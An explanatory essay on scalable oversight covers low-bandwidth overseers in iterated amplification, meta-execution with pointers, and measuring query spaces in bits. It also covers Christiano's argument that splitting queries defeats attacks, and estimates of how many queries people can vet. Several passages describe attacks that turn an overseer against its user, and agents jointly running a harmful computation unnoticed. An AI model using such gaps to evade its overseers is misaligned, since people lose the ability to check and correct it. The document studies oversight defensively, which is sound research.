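# How few distinct small queries a human overseer would need to handle

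## What a small query is and how small queries can handle large tasks

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks too large or difficult for a person to do, or even check, unaided. Many proposals rely on decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones, until each piece is easy enough that people trust a human's judgement of it. The overseer is the person who makes those judgements, or a model that stands in for that person. A query is everything the overseer sees at one moment before answering, including any results from subtasks. The query space is the set of all distinct queries the overseer may see.

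Most proposals put no limit on the query space, and the overseer reads whatever text turns up. A few, which go back mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano's writing around 2018, limit it severely, in the hope that people could go through the overseer's answer to every single query before relying on the system. How small the space can get before the system stops being able to do useful work is an open question. ("Small" describes the set, not the text. A query may fill a whole page, and if it always comes from a fixed list of a hundred pages, the query space has a hundred members.)

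### Two kinds of overseer

The setting is iterated amplification, a training method from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A human H breaks a question into subquestions, sends each to a copy of a model X, and combines the answers. X then learns to predict the answers that this team of H and the copies of X would give. As X improves slightly, so does the team, and the cycle repeats. At the start, X answers at random and H does all the work. By the end, if all goes well, X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. The introduction to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) still lists the method among the main oversight techniques.

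H doesn't need to see a whole task. Christiano and colleagues imagine a question about a hundred-page design document, where H looks only at small parts of the document and leaves the rest to subquestions. William Saunders noticed that discussions of the method were mixing two different pictures of how small those parts are, and he separated them in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018).

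His high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day for each input. They can read as much as the time allows, look at the results of any subtask, and handle arbitrary requests in ordinary language. The main requirement is that they try to be helpful. His low-bandwidth overseer may process only inputs from a finite set, and this limit applies to the results of subqueries as well as the original query. Copies of the overseer must pass anything outside the set to one another without looking at it.

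Under the second definition, a lookup table could replace the human overseer if the set of inputs is finite. One could show the human every input and record each response, and the resulting table would do the overseer's job exactly as well as the human did. Saunders therefore argues that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could together perform some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

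The argument requires the overseer's answer to depend only on the query, but real people's answers also depend on their memory of the previous query, their tiredness and their mood. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that built tools for this kind of work, addresses this by putting everything relevant into the visible workspace and letting a different person handle each step. Ought accepts that this loses anything the previous person thought but did not write down.

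A finite query space is also not enough to make a table of the overseer's answers practical. A person reading for fifteen minutes at 200 words a minute takes in 3,000 words, and the number of possible 3,000-word texts is finite but far too large for anyone to write out the table. A low-bandwidth overseer is interesting because its query space is small enough to make the table practical, but this requires a way to handle large tasks through queries that show the overseer almost nothing.

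### Meta-execution

Christiano's method for handling large tasks with small queries is meta-execution. Its basic object is the message, a piece of text that may contain pointers. A pointer is a label, such as [1], that refers to another message or to an agent (a copy of the overseer). Whoever has a pointer can pass it on without reading what it refers to. Since the messages referred to can also contain pointers, a tree of short messages can represent an object of any size. Ought's example is a novel stored as a chain of messages, each containing a sentence and a pointer to the rest of the novel.

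At the outset one agent sees one message, something like "What should an agent in state [1] do after receiving input [2]?" The task itself, however long, sits behind the two labels, so this first query reads the same for every task. From there an agent has four operations:

- **View**: follow a pointer and read the message behind it.
- **Spawn**: create a fresh agent that has seen nothing so far, and receive a pointer to it.
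- **Ask**: send an agent a message, which may contain pointers, and receive a reply.
- **Reply**: answer whoever asked, and stop.

The first agent's reply determines what the whole system does. "Meta" refers to the level at which the agents work. The system asks what the action in a situation should be, rather than asking the overseer to act in it [1], and the agents break the situation into parts. In Ought's example, the situation is a question. The agents can divide it into its first word and the rest, then divide that word into the letter R and the remaining letters, and so on. They may be able to analyse the question this way without anyone reading it all at once, which matters if doing so would make a person malfunction.

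Readers asked in the comments on Saunders's post whether meta-execution is a low-bandwidth method, and the reply was that it is a general method that matters most at low bandwidth. A high-bandwidth overseer can read a chapter of a mathematics textbook in one sitting but may still be unable to solve the harder problems. It would then need to manipulate objects it doesn't understand.

Nothing in the system changes once it exists. An agent that sorts the list [1] returns a pointer to a new, sorted list and leaves [1] as it was. Agents don't change either. If agent A answers a question, the asker gets a pointer to a new agent A′ that remembers the exchange, while the original A, which doesn't remember it, remains available. This is partly for safety. When data can't change, each agent only has to return whatever most helps the agent that asked. If agents could alter shared data, an innocent edit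 in one place could break a computation somewhere else, and every agent would need to know in advance how all the others meant to use each piece of data.

Immutability also makes the lookup table natural. Ought's *Patchwork*, a working command-line program for this style of question-answering, treats the human as a pure function from what is on the screen to an action. When a screen reappears, the program repeats the earlier action without asking the human again.

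To stop the process from running forever, the first agent gets a budget of, say, 10⁹ operations. Each view and each message uses one operation. An agent that asks a question must pass on part of its budget with the question, and the recipient returns whatever it doesn't use. An agent whose budget runs out has to reply at once, though it may reply with an error message and ask for more.

At the end, an ordinary program that cannot interpret English has to turn the final message into an action. It asks an agent what string the system should output, then what the string's first character is, then what that character's numeric code is. To get the code, it can ask whether the number is zero and whether it is odd, then halve the number, rounding down, and ask again. For the character "e", code 101, the numbers are 101, 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0. Eight answers about zero and seven about oddness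 identify the letter. If an agent replies with anything except yes or no, the program repeats the question. Fifteen questions for one letter is very slow, but each has only two acceptable answers.

### Finding the smallest number in a million

One example task is to find the smallest number in a list of a million six-digit numbers. The list is stored as a tree, in which each list is either a single item or a first half followed by a second half. The example assumes, as in Patchwork, that replies arrive unopened, and that labels restart at [1] in each agent's view. Two views that differ only in the contents behind their labels are therefore the same query.

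In a first version, agents may open whole numbers. An agent given a list with two halves asks for the smallest item in each half, opens the two replies, and returns the smaller one. Before it opens a number, the agent can be in only five situations. With one number open there are a million possible views, and with both open there are 10¹². Each time a copy of the overseer looks at a query and acts counts as one call, and the job takes about eight million calls.

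The list could grow to a billion items without adding anything to those 10¹² queries. Their number comes from the size of the items. So store each number as a digit followed by a pointer to the remaining digits, and pass the comparison to another agent:

| What the agent sees | What it does | Distinct queries |
|---|---|---|
| **"What is the smallest item in [1]?"** | View [1] | 1 |
| [1] is a single item, [2] | Reply [2] | 1 |
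| [1] is [2] followed by [3] | Ask for the smallest item in [2] | 1 |
| The same, with an unopened reply [4] | Ask for the smallest item in [3] | 1 |
| The same, with a second unopened reply [5] | Ask how [4] compares with [5] | 1 |
| The same, with a third unopened reply [6] | View [6] | 1 |
| The same, and [6] is "smaller", "equal" or "larger" | Reply [5] if "larger", otherwise [4] | 3 |
| **"How does [1] compare with [2]?"** | View [1] | 1 |
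| [1] has no digits left | Reply "equal" | 1 |
| [1] is a digit followed by [3] | View [2] | 10 |
| The same, and [2] is a digit followed by [4] | If the digits differ, reply "smaller" or "larger"; if not, ask how [3] compares with [4] | 100 |
| The digits match, with an unopened reply [5] | Reply [5] | 10 |

That makes 131 queries in total, and no agent sees more than two digits. The number of calls rises to between 11 million (if the first digits always decide the comparison) and 34 million (if every number is the same). This is at most about four times the work, but the query space is more than seven billion times smaller. A system that remembered its earlier answers, as Patchwork does, would need to consult the human at most 131 times, for a list of any length. Ought makes the same observation about computing the length of a list. If the contents are hidden, two stored workspaces, one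 for an empty list and one for a non-empty list, give the structure of the whole algorithm.

The count depends on seemingly minor details, such as how precisely agents can see their remaining budget. If they could see the exact number, up to 10⁹, each of the 131 queries might come in a billion versions. Ought ran into this problem when planning budgets for Patchwork, because two screens that differ only in the budget no longer match in memory. One remedy it lists is to round the displayed budget to the nearest power of ten, which leaves ten versions of each query for budgets up to 10⁹. Another is to put the budget behind a pointer.

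The table is also limited by the procedure that somebody worked out beforehand. It has no row for an empty list or for a letter where a digit should be, though a person looking at the whole number would have caught the letter without being told to. Each such case needs its own rows. The 131 queries also cover only one task. Coverage, the range of tasks that one query space can serve, is much harder to establish, even though pointers and recursion together are enough to carry out any computation.

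### Measuring the query space in bits

These numbers run from a hundred to far beyond a trillion, so logarithms are a convenient way to give them. A query space with S members has a size of log₂ S bits. The digit-by-digit version above has a size of 7.0 bits, and the version with whole numbers has 39.9. Independent details multiply the number of queries, so their bits add. One visible decimal digit adds 3.3 bits, two add 6.6, and the rounded budget would add another 3.3.

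Exhaustive vetting means checking every answer, and each added bit doubles the number of answers. A person could check 131 answers in an afternoon, but checking 10¹² at one per second, without breaks, would take about 32,000 years.

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* treats 10⁸ queries as probably safe to rely on and 10³⁰ as probably unsafe. Saunders translated these two sizes into more familiar terms.

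| What the overseer could see | 10⁸ queries (26.6 bits) | 10³⁰ queries (99.7 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of any image in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of five because most strings of words are nonsense. A free choice among 10,000 words carries 13.3 bits. Saunders's figure for typical English works out to about 2.7 bits a word, but it assumes very predictable prose and holds only if something keeps unusual sentences from reaching the overseer. The count for tokens, the chunks of text that language models read, also depends on whether the choice is free. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each free choice carries 16 bits, so two arbitrary tokens already allow more than 10⁸ possibilities.

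Even a toy problem with a simple method can have a surprisingly large query space when the overseer reads what it could have passed along without reading. In one task from Christiano and colleagues, the model receives a permutation σ (a rule that sends each of 64 elements to another) and has to say where an element x ends up after k applications, for k up to 63. H, played by a short program instead of a human, asks where x goes after half the steps, rounded down, then where that element goes after the same number again, and adds one more step if k is odd. H sees the question and the replies so far, so counting every combination of k, x and possible replies gives about 537 million views, or 29 bits.

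But H uses only k, never the identity of any element. With the elements behind pointers, the same method has 217 distinct queries, or 7.8 bits. The experiment did not use such pointers. It consulted H about 7,000 times over all of training, while a second model learned to imitate H from those examples. Its success shows that a model can learn a decomposition from relatively few examples. The same examples would be much less useful for vetting H, because they cover roughly one in 77,000 of the possible views, and an overseer that behaves well on all of them could still behave badly on one of the others.

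A smaller query space is easier to vet and leaves less room for an attack, meaning a query that makes the overseer stop cooperating. But every bit removed is information the overseer can no longer take into account. One commenter on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a 2018 critique of Christiano's approach, expected that overseers limited to very restricted queries would have trustworthy intentions but might not be competent enough to be useful. The commenter expected the reverse for overseers who see more, and was unsure whether any point in between would work. Another question in the discussion was whether people confined to such small inputs were just "human transistors", in which case one might as well write the program by hand. The reply was that even rather small inputs let a human express far more than hand-written code can.

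## The argument that every query breaks down into a small core

Christiano's case for small queries in *Universality and security amplification* starts from a safety concern. An overseer may be corrigible (honestly helpful to the person it serves, and willing to notice and correct mistakes) on almost every query but fail on a few, called attacks. Adding more copies of the overseer doesn't help, because an argument that persuades one copy to commit sabotage will also persuade the others. Splitting the query into pieces might help, if every piece is too simple to be an attack.

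Suppose every query has a measurable complexity. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one overseer, and k₀ the level at which queries become too simple to split further. Christiano hopes that k₀ is lower than kₐ. In that case, if splitting always gives strictly simpler queries, an input as complex as the simplest attack reaches individual overseers only in harmless pieces, so an attack on the group must be more complex. A group whose members are themselves such groups should be even harder to attack, and repeating this enough times might make attacks impossible.

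In one of his examples, the overseer fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, an agent receives only "the sentence with list of words [1]". Separate copies of the agent look at the words, and other copies assemble the meaning as "the assertion that [1] satisfies property [2]", so no copy has to read the phrase. An attacker would have to find an input that leads the agents to write the phrase themselves, and the agents can make this harder by randomly varying their wording.

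Christiano's general argument requires a way to split queries (meta-execution), a measure of their complexity, and a reason to think that splitting lowers it. It also requires that queries with complexity below k₀ be safe, which depends on how many of them people can check, and that a group of corrigible members be corrigible as a whole.

### Measuring how guessable a query is

Christiano defines complexity by imagining that someone asks him to pick a query at random. He could do this in many ways, such as typing a random string, asking about an event in his life, or dividing all possible questions into a hierarchy and flipping coins to move down it. He excludes only strategies that are actively evil. He supposes that half the time he uses the most important strategy, which is to draw a query by this same process and then pick at random one of the queries that come up in answering it.

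Let µ(Q) be the probability that the whole process produces the query Q. The complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. Someone repeatedly drawing queries from µ would need an average of 1/µ(Q), or 2 to the power k(Q), draws to get Q. A query that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a billion has about 30.

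The definition of µ is recursive, but this isn't a problem because each draw has an even chance of going down one more level. A draw goes down one level on average and very rarely more than ten.

A limit on complexity also limits the query space. Every query with a complexity below k₀ has a probability above 2^(−k₀), and probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are fewer than 2^k₀ such queries. Christiano calls the result of his proposal an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion most common queries, a query space of 30 bits.

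Christiano extends the measure to a source of queries, such as a user whose questions vary. If the source produces Q with probability η(Q), its complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries. Take a user who asks one of 1,024 questions, all equally often, each with a complexity of 40 bits. The user's complexity is only 30 bits, because imitating the user takes fewer draws than producing one particular question. A single very complex question can determine this maximum even if the user almost never asks it, so he suggests a smoothed version that ignores a small fraction ε of the probability.

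### When a subquery is simpler than its parent

Take a subquery Q′ and list all the queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on that can give rise to it. Call these its parents, and suppose that answering any one of them involves N subqueries. One way to draw Q′ from µ is to use the half-the-time strategy (probability ½), draw one of the parents, and then pick Q′ from that parent's N subqueries (probability 1/N). Adding this up over all the parents gives

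µ(Q′) > ½ × (1/N) × Σµ(Qᵢ) = Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The inequality is strict because Christiano's other strategies also have some chance of producing Q′. If a parent Q has at most 1/(2N) of the total Σµ(Qᵢ), then µ(Q) is no larger than the right-hand side, so µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q) and k(Q′) is less than k(Q). If this holds for every parent, the subquery Q′ is simpler than all of them.

If a query splits into N subqueries, someone who sees only one of them must have at most a 1/(2N) chance of guessing which parent it came from. For N = 16 the limit is 1/32, so each subquery has to discard about 5 bits of information about its parent. One bit comes from the even chance of using the strategy at all, and four come from the choice among sixteen subqueries. The requirement grows with the number of subqueries, from 2 bits for two to about 11 for a thousand.

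Christiano's example is the subquery "when did [a] happen?", which might come up in answering "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" He gives no figures for it, but some invented ones show how the condition works. Let N be 16, and let every parent have a complexity of 30 bits:

| Equally likely parents | Upper limit on the subquery's complexity |
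|---|---|
| 2 | 34 bits |
| 32 | 30 bits |
| 1,024 | 25 bits |

Two parents are far too few for the inequality to be useful. But people can ask about the causes and consequences of hundreds of events, and 512 events with two questions each would give the 1,024 parents in the last row. The subquery would then be at least 32 times as easy to guess as any of its parents. If each round of splitting removed 5 bits, it would make an attack on the group 32 times as hard to find. Christiano was looking for this kind of growth, because adding a fixed amount of difficulty each time would take too many rounds.

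The parents needn't be equally likely. If the Great Depression question had a quarter of the total probability, the inequality would allow the subquery to be up to 3 bits more complex than that parent. This may be harmless, because such a common question is fairly simple. The inequality also leaves out every other way of drawing the subquery. Christiano points out that a subquery of a much simpler kind may be more likely than its parent even if nobody reaches it by splitting. Varied inputs help too, because they increase the effective number of parents.

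The discarded information may still matter. An agent who sees only "when did [a] happen?" can't tell whether the parent needs the exact day or just the year. The parent could ask for the exact day, but fewer parents would ask that question, so the reduction in complexity would be smaller.

The condition also limits the number of distinct queries. Suppose P equally likely queries each have N subqueries, drawn from a pool of C distinct ones. There are then P × N links between queries and subqueries, so a subquery has P × N / C parents on average. The condition requires at least 2N parents, so C can be at most half of P. If the links are evenly spread, the pool of distinct queries has to shrink by at least half at every level. Getting from 10³⁰, a size Christiano considers probably unsafe, to 10⁸, which he considers probably safe, takes 73 halvings. A task that split in two at each of 73 levels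 would take about 10²² calls, unless the system could reuse earlier answers or the pool shrank much faster.

### Where the descent can stall

Christiano was certain that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one. One weakness is that k measures how guessable a query is, not how long or how hard to understand it is. A famous speech may run to several pages and still have a low complexity, because a person picking texts at random might well think of it. Twenty random letters fit on one line but have a complexity of about 98 bits if one draw in twenty produces a random string of that length. So an overseer who sees only low-complexity queries might still have to read whole pages. The measure also depends on whose strategies it uses, since an astronomer and a chef would think of different questions.

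The inequality also doesn't account for replies. It compares a question with the question that gave rise to it, but an overseer who opens a reply sees both the original question and the reply. Suppose the agent working on the Great Depression question opens a date and finds one of 128 plausible years. Guessing what the agent now sees includes guessing the year, which adds 7 bits, more than the 5 that the split removed. Meta-execution can avoid this by leaving the date unopened and asking another agent whether it falls before 1929. For the argument to hold, someone has to find a similar workaround for every reply that would add too many bits.

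Christiano names one missing ingredient, small-set expansion. He invited others to take up the analysis and expected to come back to it himself. Think of the queries as points, with a link from each subquery to every question it helps to answer. The graph is a small-set expander if every sufficiently small set of points has many links leading out of it, relative to the number of links that stay inside. (The requirement covers only small sets because a set that contains nearly everything has little left to link to.)

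An artificial example shows what can go wrong without this property. In some board game, every position allows 16 moves and can arise from 16 others. Overseers answer "who wins from this position?" by asking the same question about each of the 16 positions that could come next. Each subquery has 16 equally likely parents with 1/16 of the probability each, twice the permitted 1/32. If µ starts even across the positions, it stays even, and every position has the same complexity. However many moves ahead the overseers look, they never reach a simpler query, and the query space contains every position in the game.

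Questions about this game form a small set with almost no links to other questions, so a small-set expander could not contain them. A better decomposition might break a position into patterns that also appear in other games or in geometry. The subqueries would then have many more parents, and their complexity would fall. But nobody has shown that people can always find such a decomposition, and Christiano concedes that some skills, such as translation, may not split at all. He proposes to split those tasks anyway and accept worse results.

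Even a steady fall in complexity could end too early. The threshold k₀ is the complexity at which people run out of ways to split a query, so they can't choose it. If k₀ were 60 bits, every step above it could satisfy Christiano's condition and the overseer would still face up to 10¹⁸ queries, ten billion times the 10⁸ that Christiano felt safe relying on.

There may also be attacks that splitting doesn't remove. Christiano considered an argument that wrongly convinces an overseer, and that still seems convincing when the overseer reviews an abstract record of how they evaluated it, then a record of that review, and so on at every level. If such an argument exists, no number of rounds can make attacking the system harder than finding that argument. He couldn't construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that held up under so much scrutiny should count as an attack.

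The step from corrigible members to a corrigible group is also weak. Christiano gives the example of a group that asks "What does the user want?", gets back a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues its own guess at the user's values, whether or not the user would agree. One critic pointed out that agents exchanging small messages can carry out any computation, so an input could in effect be a harmful program that they run without any agent seeing anything suspicious. Showing each agent less might make such inputs harder to notice. Christiano later added a note to his earlier writing on the problem, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it had become clear meta-execution could not work on its own.

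### The core for reasoning

Christiano asks whether the impoverished overseer would still be universal, meaning that a large enough group of copies could become arbitrarily smart. If so, the queries below k₀ form what he calls a core for reasoning. A lookup table of a human's answers to those queries could then produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour if consulted enough times.

Even an "arbitrarily smart" group would lack a great deal of knowledge, including some that individual people have. Christiano thinks this could be acceptable if the group learns to make good use of outside information, such as dictionaries and human experts. The group would have to weigh the value of each source against the risk of relying on it, so part of the safety problem would remain, though it would be separate from the problem of training the system.

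If humans are universal, some core must exist. Only finitely many questions are short enough for a person to put into words in a lifetime, and the set of all of them is a core. But that set is enormous. At Saunders's rate for ordinary English, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ texts of 3,000 words alone, and a person could write much longer ones in a lifetime.

The existence of a small core is a separate conjecture. People might be universal only because they can hold a long argument in mind and notice how its parts relate. If so, a group limited to short queries could get stuck no matter how large it grew. Christiano thought that finding a small core would probably require a better understanding of intelligence, and he considered it a natural problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. If that kind of research turned out to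 be valuable, he expected it would most likely be because it had found an explicit core that others could combine with iterated amplification. He expected the core to be something closer to a solution to metaphilosophy, a method that automates how people try to answer questions such as which theory of rational decision is correct. He did not expect it to contain the answers to those questions.

Christiano was more confident that a small core could be powerful than that it could be safe. In a discussion of creative insight, he argued that if an AI system can learn creativity through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), then amplification from a small core can learn it too, because the agents can carry out the same search. He answered the objection that such a search would take exponentially long by pointing to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It explores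 a small part of the tree of possible moves, trains a model to imitate the result, and uses that model to search deeper next time. Christiano thinks the difficult part is getting the benefit of the search without also producing something that works against the user.

He estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core that people understand, and about a 50% chance that it will use a messy core learned from humans. Because these odds assume success, anyone who doubts amplification should put the overall probability of an explicit core well below one half. A messy core might be too large for anyone to check in full. He wrote elsewhere that if iterated amplification works at all, there is a 50% or better chance of reducing the human's role to small queries or removing the human altogether. He offered no calculation for either estimate.

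Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubted that looking for safe small steps made the problem any easier. He argued that if people could inspect single steps of thought for properties that add up to intelligence and corrigibility, they would already have solved the alignment problem and could use the same knowledge to build a safe AI directly. Christiano agreed that they would have solved the alignment problem, but he rejected the second conclusion because people might be able to tell which steps were safe without knowing which were effective, and an AI built from that knowledge alone could be very inefficient. He also thought Yudkowsky had misread his proposal.

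### Later attempts

No one appears to have published a list of queries that could serve as a core, or a proof that splitting leads to a small set, and the related work addresses neighbouring problems. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* introduces "ascription universality", which tries to capture the idea that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He believes that the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether an idealised, unlimited tree of humans consulting copies of themselves has this property. But the property concerns what the whole system knows, so a tree of people who each read for a day could have it just as well as a tree of people who each see two words. A proof of ascription universality would therefore not by itself establish a small core.

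Formal work on debate, in which AI systems argue and a human judges, has progressed further. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces amplification and debate to the same intuition, that improving AI capabilities can strengthen the training signal from human judgement, and credits earlier work on debate with formalizing it in terms of computational complexity. Those results concern what a judge with limited computing power can decide, and they don't use µ or k.

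On metaphilosophy, the closest attempt is AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which treats philosophical reasoning as an algorithm for deriving assumptions that let people divide a domain into subdomains "that could be studied separately". Such an algorithm would help a group that has to split unfamiliar questions, and it resembles what Christiano expected a core to look like. But defining what the algorithm should achieve is far from writing down the queries and answers that would carry it out. The broader problem of metaphilosophy is also still open. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on metaphilosophy for many years, discusses, among other topics, whether people must solve it before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future.

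People seem to have gradually lost interest in Christiano's original argument rather than refuted it. When one reader later searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution", they found only one passing reference to either term from the previous three years.

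## Estimates of how many queries could be checked for attacks

Splitting queries into a small core makes a system safer only if the core contains no attacks, and somebody has to check that. Christiano's guess at how many queries could be checked is that 10⁸ is probably safe and 10³⁰ is probably unsafe. He supports the lower figure with a short calculation but gives none for the upper one.

### Ten people for a year

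Christiano imagines the overseer as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom colleagues have briefed on every problem they can think of. Other people write queries that might make the overseer stop cooperating. Christiano estimates that one person writing a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year (the exact product is closer to 250,000), so ten writers would produce about 2 million.

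The writers would be looking for attacks, and Christiano suspects that a little selection of this kind would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. Two million deliberate attempts would then match 20 million to 2 billion random queries, and 10⁸ is well within that range. He concedes that 30 seconds may be too short, but one idea can produce many queries, and the team needs to test only the ones that might work.

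He would be surprised if this search found an attack on a careful overseer, and he suspects that people could strengthen the overseer against any attack it did find. So he feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries.

The work required depends almost entirely on how much selection helps. At Christiano's rate, matching 10⁸ random queries takes 50 person-years if selection helps by a factor of 10, or six person-months if it helps by a factor of 1,000. He doesn't say how he arrived at this range. A team could estimate the factor by hiding known attacks among ordinary queries and comparing how quickly searchers and random sampling find them, but that would measure it only for kinds of attack somebody had already thought of.

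At 10³⁰ queries, the same arithmetic gives 5 × 10²¹ person-years, even with the most generous factor. Christiano felt "pretty unsafe" at that number. He wasn't sure where between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ attacks would start to appear, which leaves 73 bits of uncertainty. A large organisation could conceivably pay to check a core of 35 bits, which would take about 340 times as much checking as 10⁸ queries. A core of 50 bits would take about 11 million times as much.

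### Random draws and finite lists

Christiano's 10⁸ is the number of random draws from µ, the distribution of queries he would produce if asked to pick one at random. Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, interprets the same number as the size of a finite set of inputs. These are different tests, though 10⁸ converts to about 27 bits in both (and 10³⁰ to about 100).

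Random draws include many repeats. In 10⁸ draws, the most common queries come up thousands of times, while a query with a probability of exactly one in 10⁸ has a 37% chance of never coming up. Even if a list had 10⁸ equally likely queries, it would take about 1.9 billion draws on average to see them all. Some draws also fall outside any short list. In one of Christiano's illustrations, he types a uniformly random string 5% of the time, so 5 million of the 10⁸ draws would be gibberish that a low-bandwidth overseer would never see.

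Drawing 10⁸ queries without finding an attack therefore still leaves part of a 10⁸-member list untested. Christiano eventually proposes that his impoverished overseer answer the billion most common queries, ten times the number he felt pretty safe about.

The number of queries to check also grows with the length of a conversation. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages, and an overseer who remembers earlier messages is in effect answering all of them together. A list of 1,000 permitted messages allows a billion different three-message conversations. Meta-execution has the same problem, because an agent that has answered one question remembers it when answering the next. Keeping the query space small therefore requires limiting the length of each agent's conversation.

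### How much text fits in 27 bits

Saunders's conversions to pixels, letters and arbitrary words are simple division, and the same method works for tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses OLMo 2 1B, among other language models, to measure English text. That model's tokenizer has 100,278 distinct tokens, so each free choice of token carries 16.6 bits. At that size, 10⁸ queries are enough to cover every possible single token but not every pair, and six tokens give about 10³⁰ possibilities.

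Saunders's figures for typical English, 10 words and 38 words, look wrong. They imply about 2.6 bits per word, far below the published estimates. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon calculated from word frequencies that an English word carries 11.82 bits on average, then divided by an average length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits per *letter*. Dividing 26.6 and 99.7 bits by 2.62 gives 10.2 and 38.0, so Saunders's 10 and 38 "words" are probably letters. He doesn't show his working, but two matches this close would be an odd coincidence.

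Estimates that take context into account give somewhat longer texts. Shannon had a subject guess a passage one character at a time. With about 100 characters already known, the subject guessed the next one correctly at the first attempt 80 times out of 100, from which Shannon estimated that each new character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites a figure of about 1.22 bits from a 2019 guessing experiment by Ren and colleagues. The estimates listed in *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) go up to Kontoyiannis's 1.77, which he got by matching strings in a million characters by one author. At 5.5 characters a word, counting the space, these become:

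| Estimate | Bits per word | Words at 10⁸ queries | Words at 10³⁰ queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders (implied) | 2.6 | 10 | 38 |
| Shannon, lower bound with context | 3.3 | 8 | 30 |
| Ren and colleagues, guessing experiment | 6.7 | 4 | 15 |
| Kontoyiannis, string matching | 9.7 | 3 | 10 |
| Shannon, word frequencies only | 11.8 | 2 | 8 |

Measurements with language models fall in the middle of the table. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a model over 925 short stories and measured an average prediction loss of 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. At that rate, 10⁸ queries cover about 7 tokens of fiction (four or five words), and 10³⁰ cover about 27 tokens (15 to 20 words).

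All the estimates with context, though, overstate how much text the low-bandwidth overseer could handle. They measure how predictable a character is to somebody who has just read the preceding text, and this overseer sees a fragment with nothing before it. Early characters are harder to predict, so they carry more bits. By Shannon's bounds, the first carries between 3.2 and 4.0 bits. If we add up his bounds one character at a time, 26.6 bits cover between 10 and 18 characters, which is two or three words, and 99.7 bits cover about 8 to 26 words. Scheibner and colleagues found that English goes on getting more predictable out to around 10,000 characters of context, so a long document takes fewer bits per word than a short one, but an overseer who sees only fragments doesn't benefit from this.

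An attacker would also have no reason to write ordinary English. If outsiders can influence a query's wording, it is safer to use the conversion for free choices, which allows two words at 10⁸ and seven at 10³⁰.

None of this limits the length of the texts on a list someone designs, but the designer has to decide in advance which sentences the overseers will need.

### Sampling and checking everything

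Suppose a team tests n random queries and finds no attacks. If a fraction p of all queries, weighted by how often they come up, were attacks, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the attack rate is below 3/n. That limit is one in 670,000 for 2 million random queries and one in 33 million for 100 million.

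Even if a sample of 10⁸ queries contains no attacks, the attack rate could be as high as one in 33 million, which is not very rare for a system that makes an enormous number of calls. Finding the smallest of a million numbers took up to 34 million calls in the digit-by-digit version, so a job of that size would run into about one attack at that rate. A single attack could be enough to compromise the job, because outvoting a corrupted copy helps only against random lapses, and Saunders points out that such a copy can pass the attack on to others.

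The bound also doesn't cover queries that somebody chose deliberately. If one member of a 10⁸-member list is an attack, a team that tests a million distinct members has a 99% chance of missing it, but an adversary who finds it can use it every time.

Exhaustive vetting closes this gap. At 30 seconds each, 10⁸ queries take 833,000 hours, or about 417 person-years of 2,000 hours. A hundred people could finish in a little over four years. The billion queries of the impoverished overseer would take them 42. That is expensive, but it isn't absurd for a table that would need checking only once, and whose entries would never get tired or change their minds afterwards. (Somebody also has to fill in the table. If a human answers every query at the same speed, that is another 417 person-years.)

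People who check 10⁸ answers will make mistakes. If each checker overlooks one attack in a hundred, a second independent check reduces this to one in 10,000. But the two checkers' mistakes may not be independent, since a query persuasive enough to mislead a careful overseer might well persuade both checkers that the overseer's answer was reasonable.

A test sample can miss failures even in a small space of inputs. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied a type of neural network whose learned computation can be converted into readable Python code. One program, trained to label each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, was correct on every list in its test sample. A logic solver then found a failure. Given seven copies of the number 4, the program counted seven but answered six. Its training data had contained no list with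 a count of seven, so seven was not among the answers it could give.

Lee and colleagues then ran a similar model on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, an 18-bit space. The model got 42 wrong, about one in 8,000, and in each of those lists some value appeared six or seven times. A uniform random sample of 2,000 lists would have had a more than 75% chance of missing all 42. Lee and colleagues retrained five models with more examples of high counts, and all five answered every list correctly.

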